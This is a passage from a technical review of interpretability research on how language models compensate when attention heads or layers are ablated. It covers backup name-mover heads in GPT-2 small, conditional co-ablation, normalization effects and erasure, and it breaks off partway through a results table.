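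This measure is close to the compensatory effect, but it starts from the change in the model's actual output, so it also includes any change in the final normalization. The sum that McGrath and colleagues use has no separate term for that change. This matters for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, the open model that Rushing and Nanda studied most closely. Attention and MLP run in parallel in this model, so no component comes after those heads. Even so, removing one often lowered the logit by less than the head's direct effect, which only normalization can explain.

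One study ablated every head of Pythia-1B in turn on one million tokens of the Pile, the model's training text. It also tested other Pythia models, two sizes of GPT-2 and Llama-7B. A head tends to have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so the study looked separately at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Across model families and sizes, ablating many of the heads in later layers led to repair on those tokens.

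The repair was usually partial, so the average logit still fell slightly but noticeably. The amount of repair also varied greatly between tokens, even for a single head. On some tokens, repair exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the model predicted the correct token better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects, but they showed no clear relation to how much the logit changed when the head was ablated. Much of the noise remained, although Rushing and Nanda had hoped that ablating heads instead of layers would give cleaner results.

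The paper gives no overall percentage comparable to the 70% for Chinchilla. Most direct effects are close to zero, so dividing by them produces enormous ratios that dominate any average. The paper also explicitly rejects summaries such as "late heads are 70% repaired" because heads differ so much.

Repair may not extend to every kind of head. Rushing and Nanda mention anecdotally that they did not see it for heads that attend to the previous token or for induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Their measure covers only direct effects on the next token. If a head mainly supplies information to later heads, later components could replace that information without the measure detecting it.

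### Newer and larger models

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent measurement. It compares six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. The models again had to complete sentences of the "Mary and John" kind with the right name, and their score was the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name.

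The same number of heads contributes different amounts in different models, so removing one head from each would not be a fair comparison. Gupta and colleagues instead zeroed as many of the top-ranked heads as it took to remove roughly the same direct effect from each model, scaling down the last head where necessary. These are therefore removals of small sets and not of single heads. They split the outcome exactly:

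H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct effect removed and H is the resulting fall in the output. R is the change in a few heads that already oppose the correct name in the intact model, B is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of the final normalization. On 2,000 prompts that they had not used to choose the heads, they found the following:

| Pythia model | Direct effect removed (logits) | Fall in the output (logits) | Share of the loss that remains |
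|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | None |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | None |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | None |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 54% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 68% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 68% |

In the three smallest models, the output rose slightly. These heads supply about 0.8 logits of the preference for the right name, but someone who looked only at total effects would conclude that they do nothing for the task. In the three largest models, more than half of the loss reached the output. Checks on OPT, another family of open models, supported the trend.

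Larger models still compensate. When Gupta and colleagues stopped the most responsive heads in the 12-billion-parameter model from responding, by fixing them at their normal outputs, the loss grew by about 0.30 logits. Yet the net change across all the responding attention heads was only 0.07, possibly because some heads moved in the helpful direction and others moved against it. Accounting for 90% of the positive response took 1 head in the 1-billion model and 34 in the 12-billion model, so in larger models the response may be both more spread out and harder to see in a total.

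This is too little evidence for a general law about size. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% of its loss in the middle layers, whereas Pythia 6.9B restored about a third. The two experiments used different models, tasks, units of ablation and replacement values, and any of these could explain the gap. The comparison across Pythia sizes is cleaner, but it covers only one task with templated sentences and one training run at each size.

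This can happen even when a component is only partly lost. In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues also stored the weights of ten heads at very low precision, using a deliberately poor method, and left the heads running. The heads' direct effect fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

More recent chat models also compensate for ablations. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B did so roughly in proportion to the amount of signal removed.

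*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) provides indirect evidence from a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers skipped one layer at a time on ten school maths problems and measured how much each later layer's output changed relative to its normal size. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed later layers considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although the second-half layers mattered just as much for the current prediction. This suggests that late layers mostly make separate contributions instead of standing in for one another. However, the measure captures only the size of a change, not whether it helps the answer, so a small change in the right direction could still offset part of the loss caused by skipping a layer.

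### Does dropout cause backups?

Models compensate for ablations, which is odd because no part goes missing in normal use. The researchers who first described backup heads, in GPT-2 small, suggested that dropout was responsible, since it trains a network not to depend on any one unit.

McGrath and colleagues consider the dropout hypothesis disproved by their Chinchilla result, because the model was trained without any form of dropout, including methods that skip whole layers at random. They are right if the hypothesis is that compensation requires dropout. Dropout could still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2, and testing that would take two models that differ only in whether they were trained with it.

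*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* cites earlier work with similar results in image networks. Networks with a residual stream tolerated the deletion of layers even without such training, while convolutional networks without one did not. The architecture may therefore explain part of the robustness, but tolerance of deletion does not by itself show that later layers respond.

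In one respect, dropout may even have the opposite effect. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng et al. (2026) compared the outputs of adjacent layers with nothing ablated. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer tended to cancel part of the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two. When they changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Removing a layer should therefore also remove some of the correction, which reduces the damage from removing it.

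They did not find this pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, and tentatively link its absence to dropout, which both use. The comparison covers seven model families that differ in many other ways, so it cannot establish whether dropout is the cause. But GPT-2 still has backup heads, so cancellation between adjacent layers cannot fully explain compensation.

In place of the dropout hypothesis, McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates may occasionally break a component, causing a kind of "natural dropout". Being able to tolerate the loss would then help the network during training, even if it never helps afterwards.

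Another possible source of redundancy is the data. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) trained identical small transformers on two kinds of artificial sequence. In one kind, a hidden variable influenced every segment of a sequence, so different segments gave separate clues to the same fact. The other kind had similar surface statistics but no such variable. Compensation for removed heads appeared clearly only in the models trained on the first kind. In a larger experiment, it also appeared in a model trained on text from an artificial grammar and in OLMo-1B, a model of natural language, but not in a model trained on sequences with only short-range patterns.

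This is better evidence about causes than a comparison of released models, because the researchers changed the data and kept the architecture and training the same. Their theory fits other results less well. It implies that removing one of two redundant parts does not, on average, reduce the final support for the correct token, but McGrath and colleagues usually found a reduction, as did Rushing and Nanda.

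In the small models, the evidence for compensation after removing a whole layer was weak and was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that zeroing a layer removes several heads at once, including heads that do the same job, and that their effects on later layers partly cancel.

### What a near-zero total effect shows

If ablating a component barely changes the output, we can conclude that the model does not need that component for the measured result, on the tested inputs and with the chosen replacement value. This helps someone who wants to shrink a model, but it is little evidence of what the component did when the model ran intact.

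McGrath and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tiny models. In both, a component writes x, which equals the input u, and a later component adds f, so the output is y = x + f. In the first model, f is always −x, so the later component erases whatever the earlier one writes and y is always 0. In the second, f is 0 as long as x equals u, but becomes u if x is changed. The later component acts as a backup, and y is always u.

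Setting x to zero leaves the output unchanged in both models, so the total effect is zero. The direct effect of the ablated component is u in both. The compensatory effect is also the same, because f rises by u in each, from −u to 0 in the first model and from 0 to u in the second. The models differ in the value of f before the ablation, and only the second had a signal in its output that needed replacing.

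A small average effect can also result from large effects that cancel. Rushing and Nanda found losses on some tokens and improvements on others after removing the same head, so an average of zero would not show that the head was idle on every token.

Yes-or-no measures can hide a real contribution in trained models too, as in the worked example. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models answering questions about images that conflict with what the models have learned. Removing a group of 21 heads that favour the learned answer changed many of Qwen-VL 7B's predictions. In 85.5% of those cases, removing no single head changed the prediction. The figure was 35.3% for PaliGemma 3B, where one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Single removals still lowered the learned answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. The heads' contributions add up, so self-repair isn't needed to explain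 why removing one head can leave the prediction unchanged.

Rushing and Nanda's results are fairly reassuring for finding the main parts of a circuit. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they should still stand out even if repair hides much of their effect. The risk of missing a component is greater if it is borderline or if repair is complete on the task being studied. Complete repair does happen in the smaller Pythia models on at least one widely studied task.

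A small effect is also hard to interpret. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied an image classifier that combines attention with another kind of sequence-processing layer. They replaced each block's output with its mean and compared the damage with that from a change of the same size with shuffled entries. In the smallest model, ablating a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled changes did almost exactly as much damage. Most of the small loss therefore came from disturbing the network at that point, regardless of what the block had computed. In DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled changes. A similar comparison would be worth making for language models before treating a small loss as evidence of what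 a head does.

Even recording the direct effect alongside the total effect does not reveal a backup head that is silent in the intact model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that such a head can be indistinguishable from one that has nothing to do with the task. They construct a model in which two components have the same activation, the same influence on the output under small changes and the same effect when ablated alone. Only one of them ever becomes important, and this happens when a certain set of other components is removed. No score based on those three measurements can tell the two components apart, however many prompts are used.

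## Removing several heads together to expose backups

Researchers look for backup heads that have no visible effect in the intact model by first removing the heads they back up and then examining the remaining heads. The best-studied example comes from a task in which GPT-2 small has to choose between two names.

### The indirect object task

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called this task indirect object identification and traced how GPT-2 small does it. They measured the margin, the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the margin averaged 3.56 logits, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

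"Interpretability in the Wild" studies how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It attributes most of this ability to 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry this information to the last token, where it steers later heads away from the repeated name. Three "name movers", heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. In these labels, the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

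Most steps in this process had several heads doing the same job, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated the three they had found all at once, and the margin fell by only 5%. They then measured every head's direct effect again in the ablated model and found that other heads had taken over. Among the heads that did not already belong to another group, they kept the eight with the largest direct effects and called them backup name movers.

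Wang and colleagues counted eight backup heads using a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the last two attend mainly to the repeated name. Further training can turn a backup into a regular name mover. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 small further on sentences of this kind. After three passes through the data, backup head 10.10 behaved like a name mover, and its contribution had risen from 0.4 to 1.8 logits.

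### When losses do not add up

Gong and colleagues removed the name-mover heads and the backup heads, separately and together, by replacing their outputs with zeros. With no heads removed, the margin on the sentences they tested was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of the losses from removing each head alone | Loss from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
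| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone causes little loss because the other group is still there. Removing both caused a loss 1.9 times the sum of the single-head losses. For random sets of the same size, the joint loss was close to the sum.

Removing all 11 heads still leaves half the margin, so other parts of the model must also support the correct name. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, while that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39. The other heads therefore compensated slightly more than the backups did, in part because some of them had been reducing support for the correct name and now reduced it less.

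The usual measure of how far two ablations depart from simple addition is their interaction:

I(A, B) = loss(A and B) − loss(A) − loss(B)

The difference between the joint loss and the sum of the separate losses is zero if the losses add up. For the two groups in the table, it is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. A positive difference means that losing one group makes the other more important. This is better evidence of a backup than finding that a joint ablation has an effect that single ablations don't. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, for example, removing 21 heads together changed many predictions that no single removal changed, but the small effects of individual heads could have added up to produce those changes.

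Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, repeated the group ablations with mean outputs instead of zeros. On one template, removing the name movers reduced performance by 0.463 logits and removing the backups reduced it by 0.350. Removing both reduced it by 1.869, about 1.06 more than the sum of the separate effects. Averaged across four sentence frames with the names in either order, this interaction was about 1.08 with means and 1.27 with zeros.

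Erramilli found an even larger interaction between the name movers and two heads that lower the correct name's logit. Removing those two heads raised the margin by 2.27 logits in the intact model, but by only 0.44 after the name movers had been removed. This interaction is positive, as it is for backup heads, so the sign of an interaction cannot distinguish backups from heads that oppose the name movers.

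The loss from removing the name movers alone varies between experiments. Wang and colleagues found 5%, while a loss of 0.28 from a margin of 2.57 is 11%. Neither work explains the gap, but their methods differed in two ways:

- **Replacement value.** Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over sentences built from the same template with three different names. This preserves the fact that the head is outputting a name, which zeros remove.
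- **Sentences.** Wang and colleagues averaged over 15 templates, on which the intact margin was 3.56. Gong and colleagues used one template.

Erramilli's results suggest that either difference could be large enough. With mean ablation, the margin fell by 0.463 on one template but by about 0.30 on average across all the sentence frames and name orders. With zero ablation on the same wider set, judging from Erramilli's figures, removing the name movers raised the margin by about 0.12. The finding that removing the name movers does little harm is therefore much more robust than any particular percentage.

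The combined effect of several interventions can sometimes be predicted by adding up their separate effects. Erramilli also pushed the activations of Qwen2.5-7B along eight directions, one in each of eight layers, that separate harmful from harmless prompts, and measured how much more likely the model was to begin its answer with a refusal than with compliance. A formula that added up the effects of the eight pushes explained 98.3% of the variance on new combinations and prompts, and including all 28 pairwise interactions gave no detectable improvement. These pushes were moderate, though, and complete removal could have different effects.

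### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues developed a systematic version of the search that Wang and colleagues had done by hand, and call it conditional co-ablation. The researcher supplies a primary set, which consists of the heads whose backups are sought. Every other head is a candidate. With the three name movers as the primary set, GPT-2 small has 141 candidates. The procedure is as follows:

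1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Remove each candidate alone and record how the logits change.
3. Restore the candidates, remove the whole primary set, and record the logits as a new baseline.
4. With the primary set still missing, remove each candidate in turn and record the change from the new baseline.
5. For each candidate, subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4. Rank the candidates by the result.

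The size of a change is

E(v) = average over prompts of Σ_i p_i (v_i − v̄)²

where v_i is the change in the logit of token i, p_i is the probability the intact model gave that token, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. The measure ignores any shift that affects all logits equally, since this leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. It gives the most weight to tokens that the model considered likely, and the researcher does not have to specify the correct answer.

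The subtraction in step 5 matters because a head that was important all along can also have a large effect in step 4. A backup has a much larger effect in step 4 than in step 2, while an irrelevant head has little effect in either.

**Why the intact model is not enough.** The proof mentioned earlier, that a silent backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head, rests on a small constructed model. Let q be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is missing. A backup head b and an irrelevant head n both have activation 1, and ablation sets this to 0. The logits are

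z = z_base + [q + (1 − q)b] w

where w is the signal that favours the right answer, and n does not appear at all. In the intact model q is 1, so the term with b vanishes. Removing b changes nothing, and neither does removing n. Methods based on gradients, which estimate the effect of a small change in activation, also give zero for both. Once the primary set is gone, q is 0 and the logits become z_base + bw. Now b supplies the whole signal, and removing it deletes w, while removing n still does nothing.

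**What the growth measures.** Suppose the primary set is a single head s. Rearranging the definition of the interaction gives

effect of u once s is gone = effect of u alone + I(u, s)

In the constructed model, removing s alone does not reduce performance because b compensates. Removing b alone also has no effect, but removing both reduces performance by w. The interaction is therefore w, which accounts for the backup's entire effect.

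With two primary heads, s and t, there are more terms:

effect of u once s and t are gone = effect of u alone + I(u, s) + I(u, t) + I(u, s, t)

The last term is whatever the pairs do not explain. It can be the only one that matters, as in the earlier example, where A, B and C each write 2 and D writes 2 only if it reads less than 4. Removing D does no damage in the intact model or when only A or only B is missing, but it lowers the total by 2 when both are missing. All of D's importance is in the three-way term, so someone who tested every pair of heads but no triples would conclude that D does nothing.

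The number of terms doubles with each head added to the primary set. Conditional co-ablation measures their sum directly, without separating them. This took 283 ablation runs in GPT-2 small, while a version that measured only the pairs took 567.

### How well the ranking works

Gong and colleagues tested whether their ranking placed the eight known backups near the top. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best of the usual methods that score each head in the intact model, a gradient-based one, scored 0.665, and ablating each head alone scored 0.603. Step 4 without the subtraction scored 0.758. The pairs-only version scored 0.927, so interactions among three or more heads added little in this case.

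Even with a score of 0.941, the ranking is fairly rough. The top eight candidates included only four of the eight known backups, and the top 20 included about six. But the list of known backups is partly arbitrary, so some of the other highly ranked heads may also be backups.

The ranking depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much the model is disturbed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the margin, size of the change in output and depth in the network. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave a score of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

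Head 10.6 is a clear example of a backup. In the intact model it already attends to the correct name but contributes only 0.07 logits to the margin. Removing the name movers raises its contribution to 0.21. Gong and colleagues also tested the top eight candidates as a group by removing the name movers while holding the candidates at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond to the removal. The margin fell by 0.90 logits more than when the name movers alone were removed, compared with 0.27 for random sets of eight heads, although the results for random sets varied widely.

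The proof covers only scores that measure each head in isolation, and the real backups are not completely silent. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely the size of their output correlated with that of the name movers across prompts. This scored 0.93 without removing any heads, and ranking heads by how much they attend to the correct name scored 0.96. Someone who already understands what the primary heads do may therefore find likely backups in the intact model, but showing that these backups take over still requires removing the primary heads.

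The evidence from other settings is weaker. No other model has a comparable list of backups, so Gong and colleagues measured how much the output worsened when they prevented each head from responding to an ablation. Across 12 combinations of prompt template and primary set in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between this measure and their score averaged only 0.12, though it was positive in 11.

They also tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family on repeated sequences. In all eight, removing their top ten candidates along with the main induction heads did more damage than removing ten random heads. But on average, the gradient-based method that had scored 0.665 in GPT-2 small did about as well.

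The method also needs a good primary set to start from. Starting with one of the three name movers was enough to score 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set lowered the score to 0.74.

### OR gates

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. The usual test of a proposed circuit is to ablate everything else and see whether the model can still do the task. Wang and colleagues point out that this test can miss backups. If a model contains two circuits that can each do the task alone, as in an OR gate, either one will pass the test even though it leaves out the other.

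In the name task, the less complete circuit looked better when judged only by how closely it reproduced the full model's margin. This simplified circuit, which left out the backups and the heads that oppose the correct name, came within 0.1 logits of that margin, while the fuller circuit of 26 heads missed it by 0.46.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. It removes the same set of heads K from both the circuit C and the full model M, and compares the resulting margins F:

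incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

When the name movers are removed from both the circuit and the full model, a circuit without backups should fail while the full model still performs the task. The 26-head circuit stayed close to the full model when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class. But choosing the heads one at a time to make the gap between the two as large as possible widened it to as much as 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original margin, so even this fuller circuit is incomplete.

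Chen and colleagues explain why automated searches tend to miss parts of an OR gate. A typical search tests connections one at a time and deletes any whose removal hardly changes the output. If a gate has two inputs, the search deletes the first because the second keeps the gate on, and then has to keep the second. Which input survives depends on the search order, so different runs can find different circuits. A method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients may assign almost no effect to either input and delete both.

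Restoring connections one at a time in a corrupted run avoids this problem, so Chen and colleagues combine this search with one that removes connections. They classify connections found only by restoring as parts of OR gates, those found only by removing as parts of AND gates, and those found by both as parts of ADDER gates.

Chen and colleagues checked the classification in GPT-2 small by removing either one or two inputs to the same component. For OR gates, removing one input had little effect. For AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two, and for ADDER gates the second removal added considerable damage. The two searches must be equally strict, or ADDER connections end up in the wrong class, so Chen and colleagues make both searches keep about the same number of connections.

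Restoring has its own weakness because it inserts the output that a component produced in the intact model, which is zero for a backup that was inactive there. In the worked example, D wrote 0 in the intact run, so restoring that output would add nothing even if A, B and C were all removed. Restoring can therefore find spare copies that were already active, but finding a head that starts writing only when others fail requires recomputing its output after those heads are removed.

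Researchers should not expect removing a circuit and restoring it to give the same score. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared the two in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the scores differed by between 0.224 and 0.852 in all five circuits tested.

### Ablate and rescue

Peng and colleagues combined removal and restoration in a model with 781 million parameters and four parallel residual streams. At each layer, they set two of the streams to zero and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original, using the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). They then restored one of the two streams and calculated

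recovery = 1 − (divergence with one stream restored) / (divergence with both removed)

They held the weights that mix the streams at their normal values throughout, so the model could not reroute information by changing them.

For streams 0 and 2, restoring stream 0 recovered 81% on average and restoring stream 2 recovered 75%. Peng and colleagues conclude that the two are redundant. Streams 1 and 3 were less evenly matched, despite similar activations. Restoring stream 3 recovered 82%, and restoring stream 1 recovered 67%. The researchers found no pair in which the model needed both streams.

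However, recovery can be high even if neither stream compensates for the other. Restoring stream 0 leaves only stream 2 missing, so the formula compares a single ablation with a joint one. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two streams each supply half of the same signal, removing both changes the logits twice as much as removing one and produces four times the divergence. Restoring either stream then recovers 75%, even though their contributions only add. The approximation is less accurate for large changes, but the reported figures are close enough to 75% that they are weak evidence of anything beyond addition.

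### The cost of searching every set

The surest way to find every backup would be to ablate every possible set of components. With n components there are 2ⁿ sets, which is about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Even if we knew that the relevant set contained 11 heads, there would still be about 9 quadrillion sets to test. Gong and colleagues ran their whole procedure on GPT-2 small in less than six seconds on one graphics processor. Testing all sets of 11 heads at the same speed would take around six million years.

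Removing random sets of heads does little to expose backups, because a backup matters only when most of the heads it backs up are missing. Erramilli removed 239 different combinations of name movers, backups and opposing heads, deliberately including many that lacked at least two of the three name movers. A formula that added up the effects of the three groups explained 75.2% of the variation in the margin on held-out combinations. Including the interaction between name movers and backups raised this only to 77.4%, although that interaction was large when both groups were completely removed.

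A more efficient approach is to remove many components at once, in carefully varied combinations, and solve for their individual effects and interactions. Erramilli tried this on an artificial system with 64 components, which form 2,016 pairs. Between 64 and 72 measurements were enough to identify the interactions and predict the effects of new combinations. But only four of the 2,080 possible individual effects and pair interactions were nonzero, and a language model may not be so simple.

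Another option is to remove the circuit that a search has found and run the search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models for circuits that process whether something is animate. In each model, it removed the smallest circuit that reached a score of 0.85 for reproducing the full model's behaviour, and the second search found almost nothing that worked. This is evidence against a strong, compact backup, but there could still be a backup that is spread over many more connections, or one that would appear only with different data or a different measure of success.

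## Telling real backups from side effects of the ablation

When a later component contributes more after an ablation, it may be acting as a backup, or the increase may be a side effect of the ablation. Rushing and Nanda write that they first assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally. They became more cautious after tracing part of the repair to a rescaling step that isn't specific to any task.

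### Normalization

Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a scale S, which is proportional to the stream's length. If an ablation shortens the stream, S falls and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head with no later heads or MLPs after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

Δlogit = (S/S' − 1) × logit + (S/S') × ΔDE_head

Here S and S' are the scales before and after the ablation, and "logit" is the correct token's original logit. The first term is the boost to the existing support, and the second is the change in the head's own support, also rescaled.

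Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 1, and the ablation lowers S by about 2%, so that S/S' = 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 1 = −0.82. By the usual definition, the model has repaired 0.18 of the loss, although no other component changed its output. This small change in scale matters because it acts on the whole logit, which is usually much larger than one head's direct effect.

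Rushing and Nanda think S falls because a head that strongly supports the correct token usually writes in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. Replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text rarely lengthens the stream again. They checked one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. S fell on 100% of these tokens with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resampling.

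Zero ablation can even make a helpful head look harmful. For another last-layer head in the same model, zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had supported that token. This can happen when S falls. With a logit of 10 and a direct effect of 0.4, the formula gives a rise of about 0.1 in the logit for a 5% fall in S. Zeroing is not always so extreme, though. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 small, all three replacements changed the scale by similar amounts.

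In many layers across several models, normalization restored an average of about 30% of a head's direct effect. This figure is rough because Rushing and Nanda limited each token's share to between 0% and 100%, so the average could also mean that normalization restored the whole effect on 30% of tokens and none of it on the others. The figure is a share of the direct effect, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of the self-repair.

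Rescaling multiplies every logit by the same positive factor (ignoring any constant bias), so it can hide part of a loss but cannot make the correct token the top prediction again once another token has a higher logit.

To check for this by-product in GPT-2 small's name-choosing circuit, Gong and colleagues held the normalization scales fixed at their values from the intact run. With the scales fixed, the eight known backups kept about 80% of the growth in their ablation effects when the researchers removed the name movers, while the average growth among other heads fell below zero. The probability that the ranking placed a known backup above another head rose from 0.941 to 0.983. So the backups were real, but normalization had made them harder to distinguish from other heads.

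### Signals that later layers cancel

Some components reduce a signal that an earlier component wrote. Rushing and Nanda, following McGrath and colleagues, call this erasure. In their example, an early component P adds x to a logit, and a later component N reads P's output and adds −0.7x, which leaves 0.3x. If a researcher zeroes P, N may have nothing to cancel, so it also writes 0. The logit then falls by only 0.3x, although P's direct effect was x, and the formula counts the 0.7x difference as self-repair.

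No component has taken over P's function in this case. P and N together contributed 0.3x before the ablation and nothing after it, so the total effect correctly measures what the model lost. Rushing and Nanda call the release of a cancelled signal anti-erasure, which requires N to depend on P. If a third component drives both, N still produces its opposing output after P is removed.

To look for anti-erasure in single neurons, they ablated a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M. On the tokens where that MLP repaired most, they picked the neuron that repaired most. That neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, even though the MLP as a whole usually raised that logit.

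A few neurons can have a large effect. In the last MLP of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the strongest one made up for at least a tenth of an ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The strongest neuron varied, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. Roughly 40% of the neurons in these layers also changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out, so anti-erasure explains only part of what the MLPs did.

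Patrawala and colleagues found cancellation between adjacent layers in five of seven model families, which suggests that something like erasure is common in ordinary operation. Layers further apart mostly did not oppose each other. The cancellation was strongest in the first two thirds of the network and came mostly from the MLPs. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through pretraining, had appeared by 21%, and then grew stronger.

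In pairs of layers that showed cancellation, the next layer removes some parts of the previous layer's output and amplifies others. Patrawala and colleagues approximated the next layer by a linear function and examined its response to the 50 most prominent directions in that output. The responses clustered around −1, where the next layer deletes the signal completely, and 0.5, where it adds half as much again. In other pairs, the responses clustered around 0.

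They suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For example, at the last part of "1,808,202", a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might remove the ones that are wrong. They did not test this.

If the cancelled part is relevant to the answer, a comparison of direct and total effects would count this cancellation as self-repair, whatever its purpose and even if the model has no backups.

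But the next layer may do more than cancel. When Patrawala and colleagues completely removed a layer's output from the next layer's input, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the network. A layer that only cancelled would not have written in that direction, because there was nothing left to cancel. This could be a spare copy of the missing output, although Patrawala and colleagues caution that complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

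### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda also discuss an explanation in which backup heads exist but do not serve to protect against failure. According to the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a current guess at the output, and many layers work to reduce its error. Several heads may be able to do the same task. The first to detect that the task is needed does it and probably writes a signal that it is complete. If a researcher removes that head, the stream still indicates that the task is needed, and a later head responds.

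They offer several pieces of evidence for it:

- **Heads that respond to their own output.** They added a head's output back into the stream that the head reads. One head in GPT-2 medium then contributed less, in proportion to the amount added, as though it had read that its task was complete.
- **Backups that work without an ablation.** On general text, some of the backup name movers in GPT-2 small also move names when no head is missing.
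- **Shared triggers.** When backup name movers received the stream that the regular name movers normally read, they began moving names too.

The first finding is mixed, because other heads contributed more when they read their own output, which is harder to explain as reducing an error. The third experiment is equivalent to zeroing every component between the two groups of heads, so it is a large ablation that could have the same side effects. The second experiment avoids this problem and shows that these heads have a use in the intact model.

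There is also evidence that the hypothesis does not hold for every task. Models do not appear to repair the loss of previous-token and induction heads, and some circuits, including the one for the name task, depend on a sequence of specialized steps. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some tasks may be too basic, or too demanding, for several layers to attempt in turn. The hypothesis may therefore hold only for tasks that a single head can complete.

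### Treating an ablation as a dose

Removing a component completely compares only two states, so it cannot show how a later component responds to signal strengths in between. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the signal instead. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried much of the distinction between true and false. Swapping the core's activations between the statements in a pair removed 53–57% of the model's preference for the right answer.

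Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a' its activation on the partner. With m = (a + a')/2 and Δ = a' − a, they set the neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

The number λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 it has the same value for both statements, and at λ = −1 it has the partner's value. For example, if a = 3 and a' = 1, then m = 2 and Δ = −2, so the neuron's activation is 2 + λ.

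At each dose, they measured what a later unit r contributed. They replaced r's activation with its value on the partner statement, at the matching dose, and recorded how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. This fall is E, and a negative E means that r works against the right answer. They propose that

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The constant own_r is what r contributes when the core's signal is absent, and γ_r is the slope. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight. Typically, it contributes against the right answer in the intact model, and does so less as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

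The fitted lines for four neurons, one from each model, illustrate this. All four neurons are counterweights, and they were chosen from among the best fits.

| Model | Intact, λ = 1 | Signal removed, λ = 0 | Signal reversed, λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.85 | −0.20 | +0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
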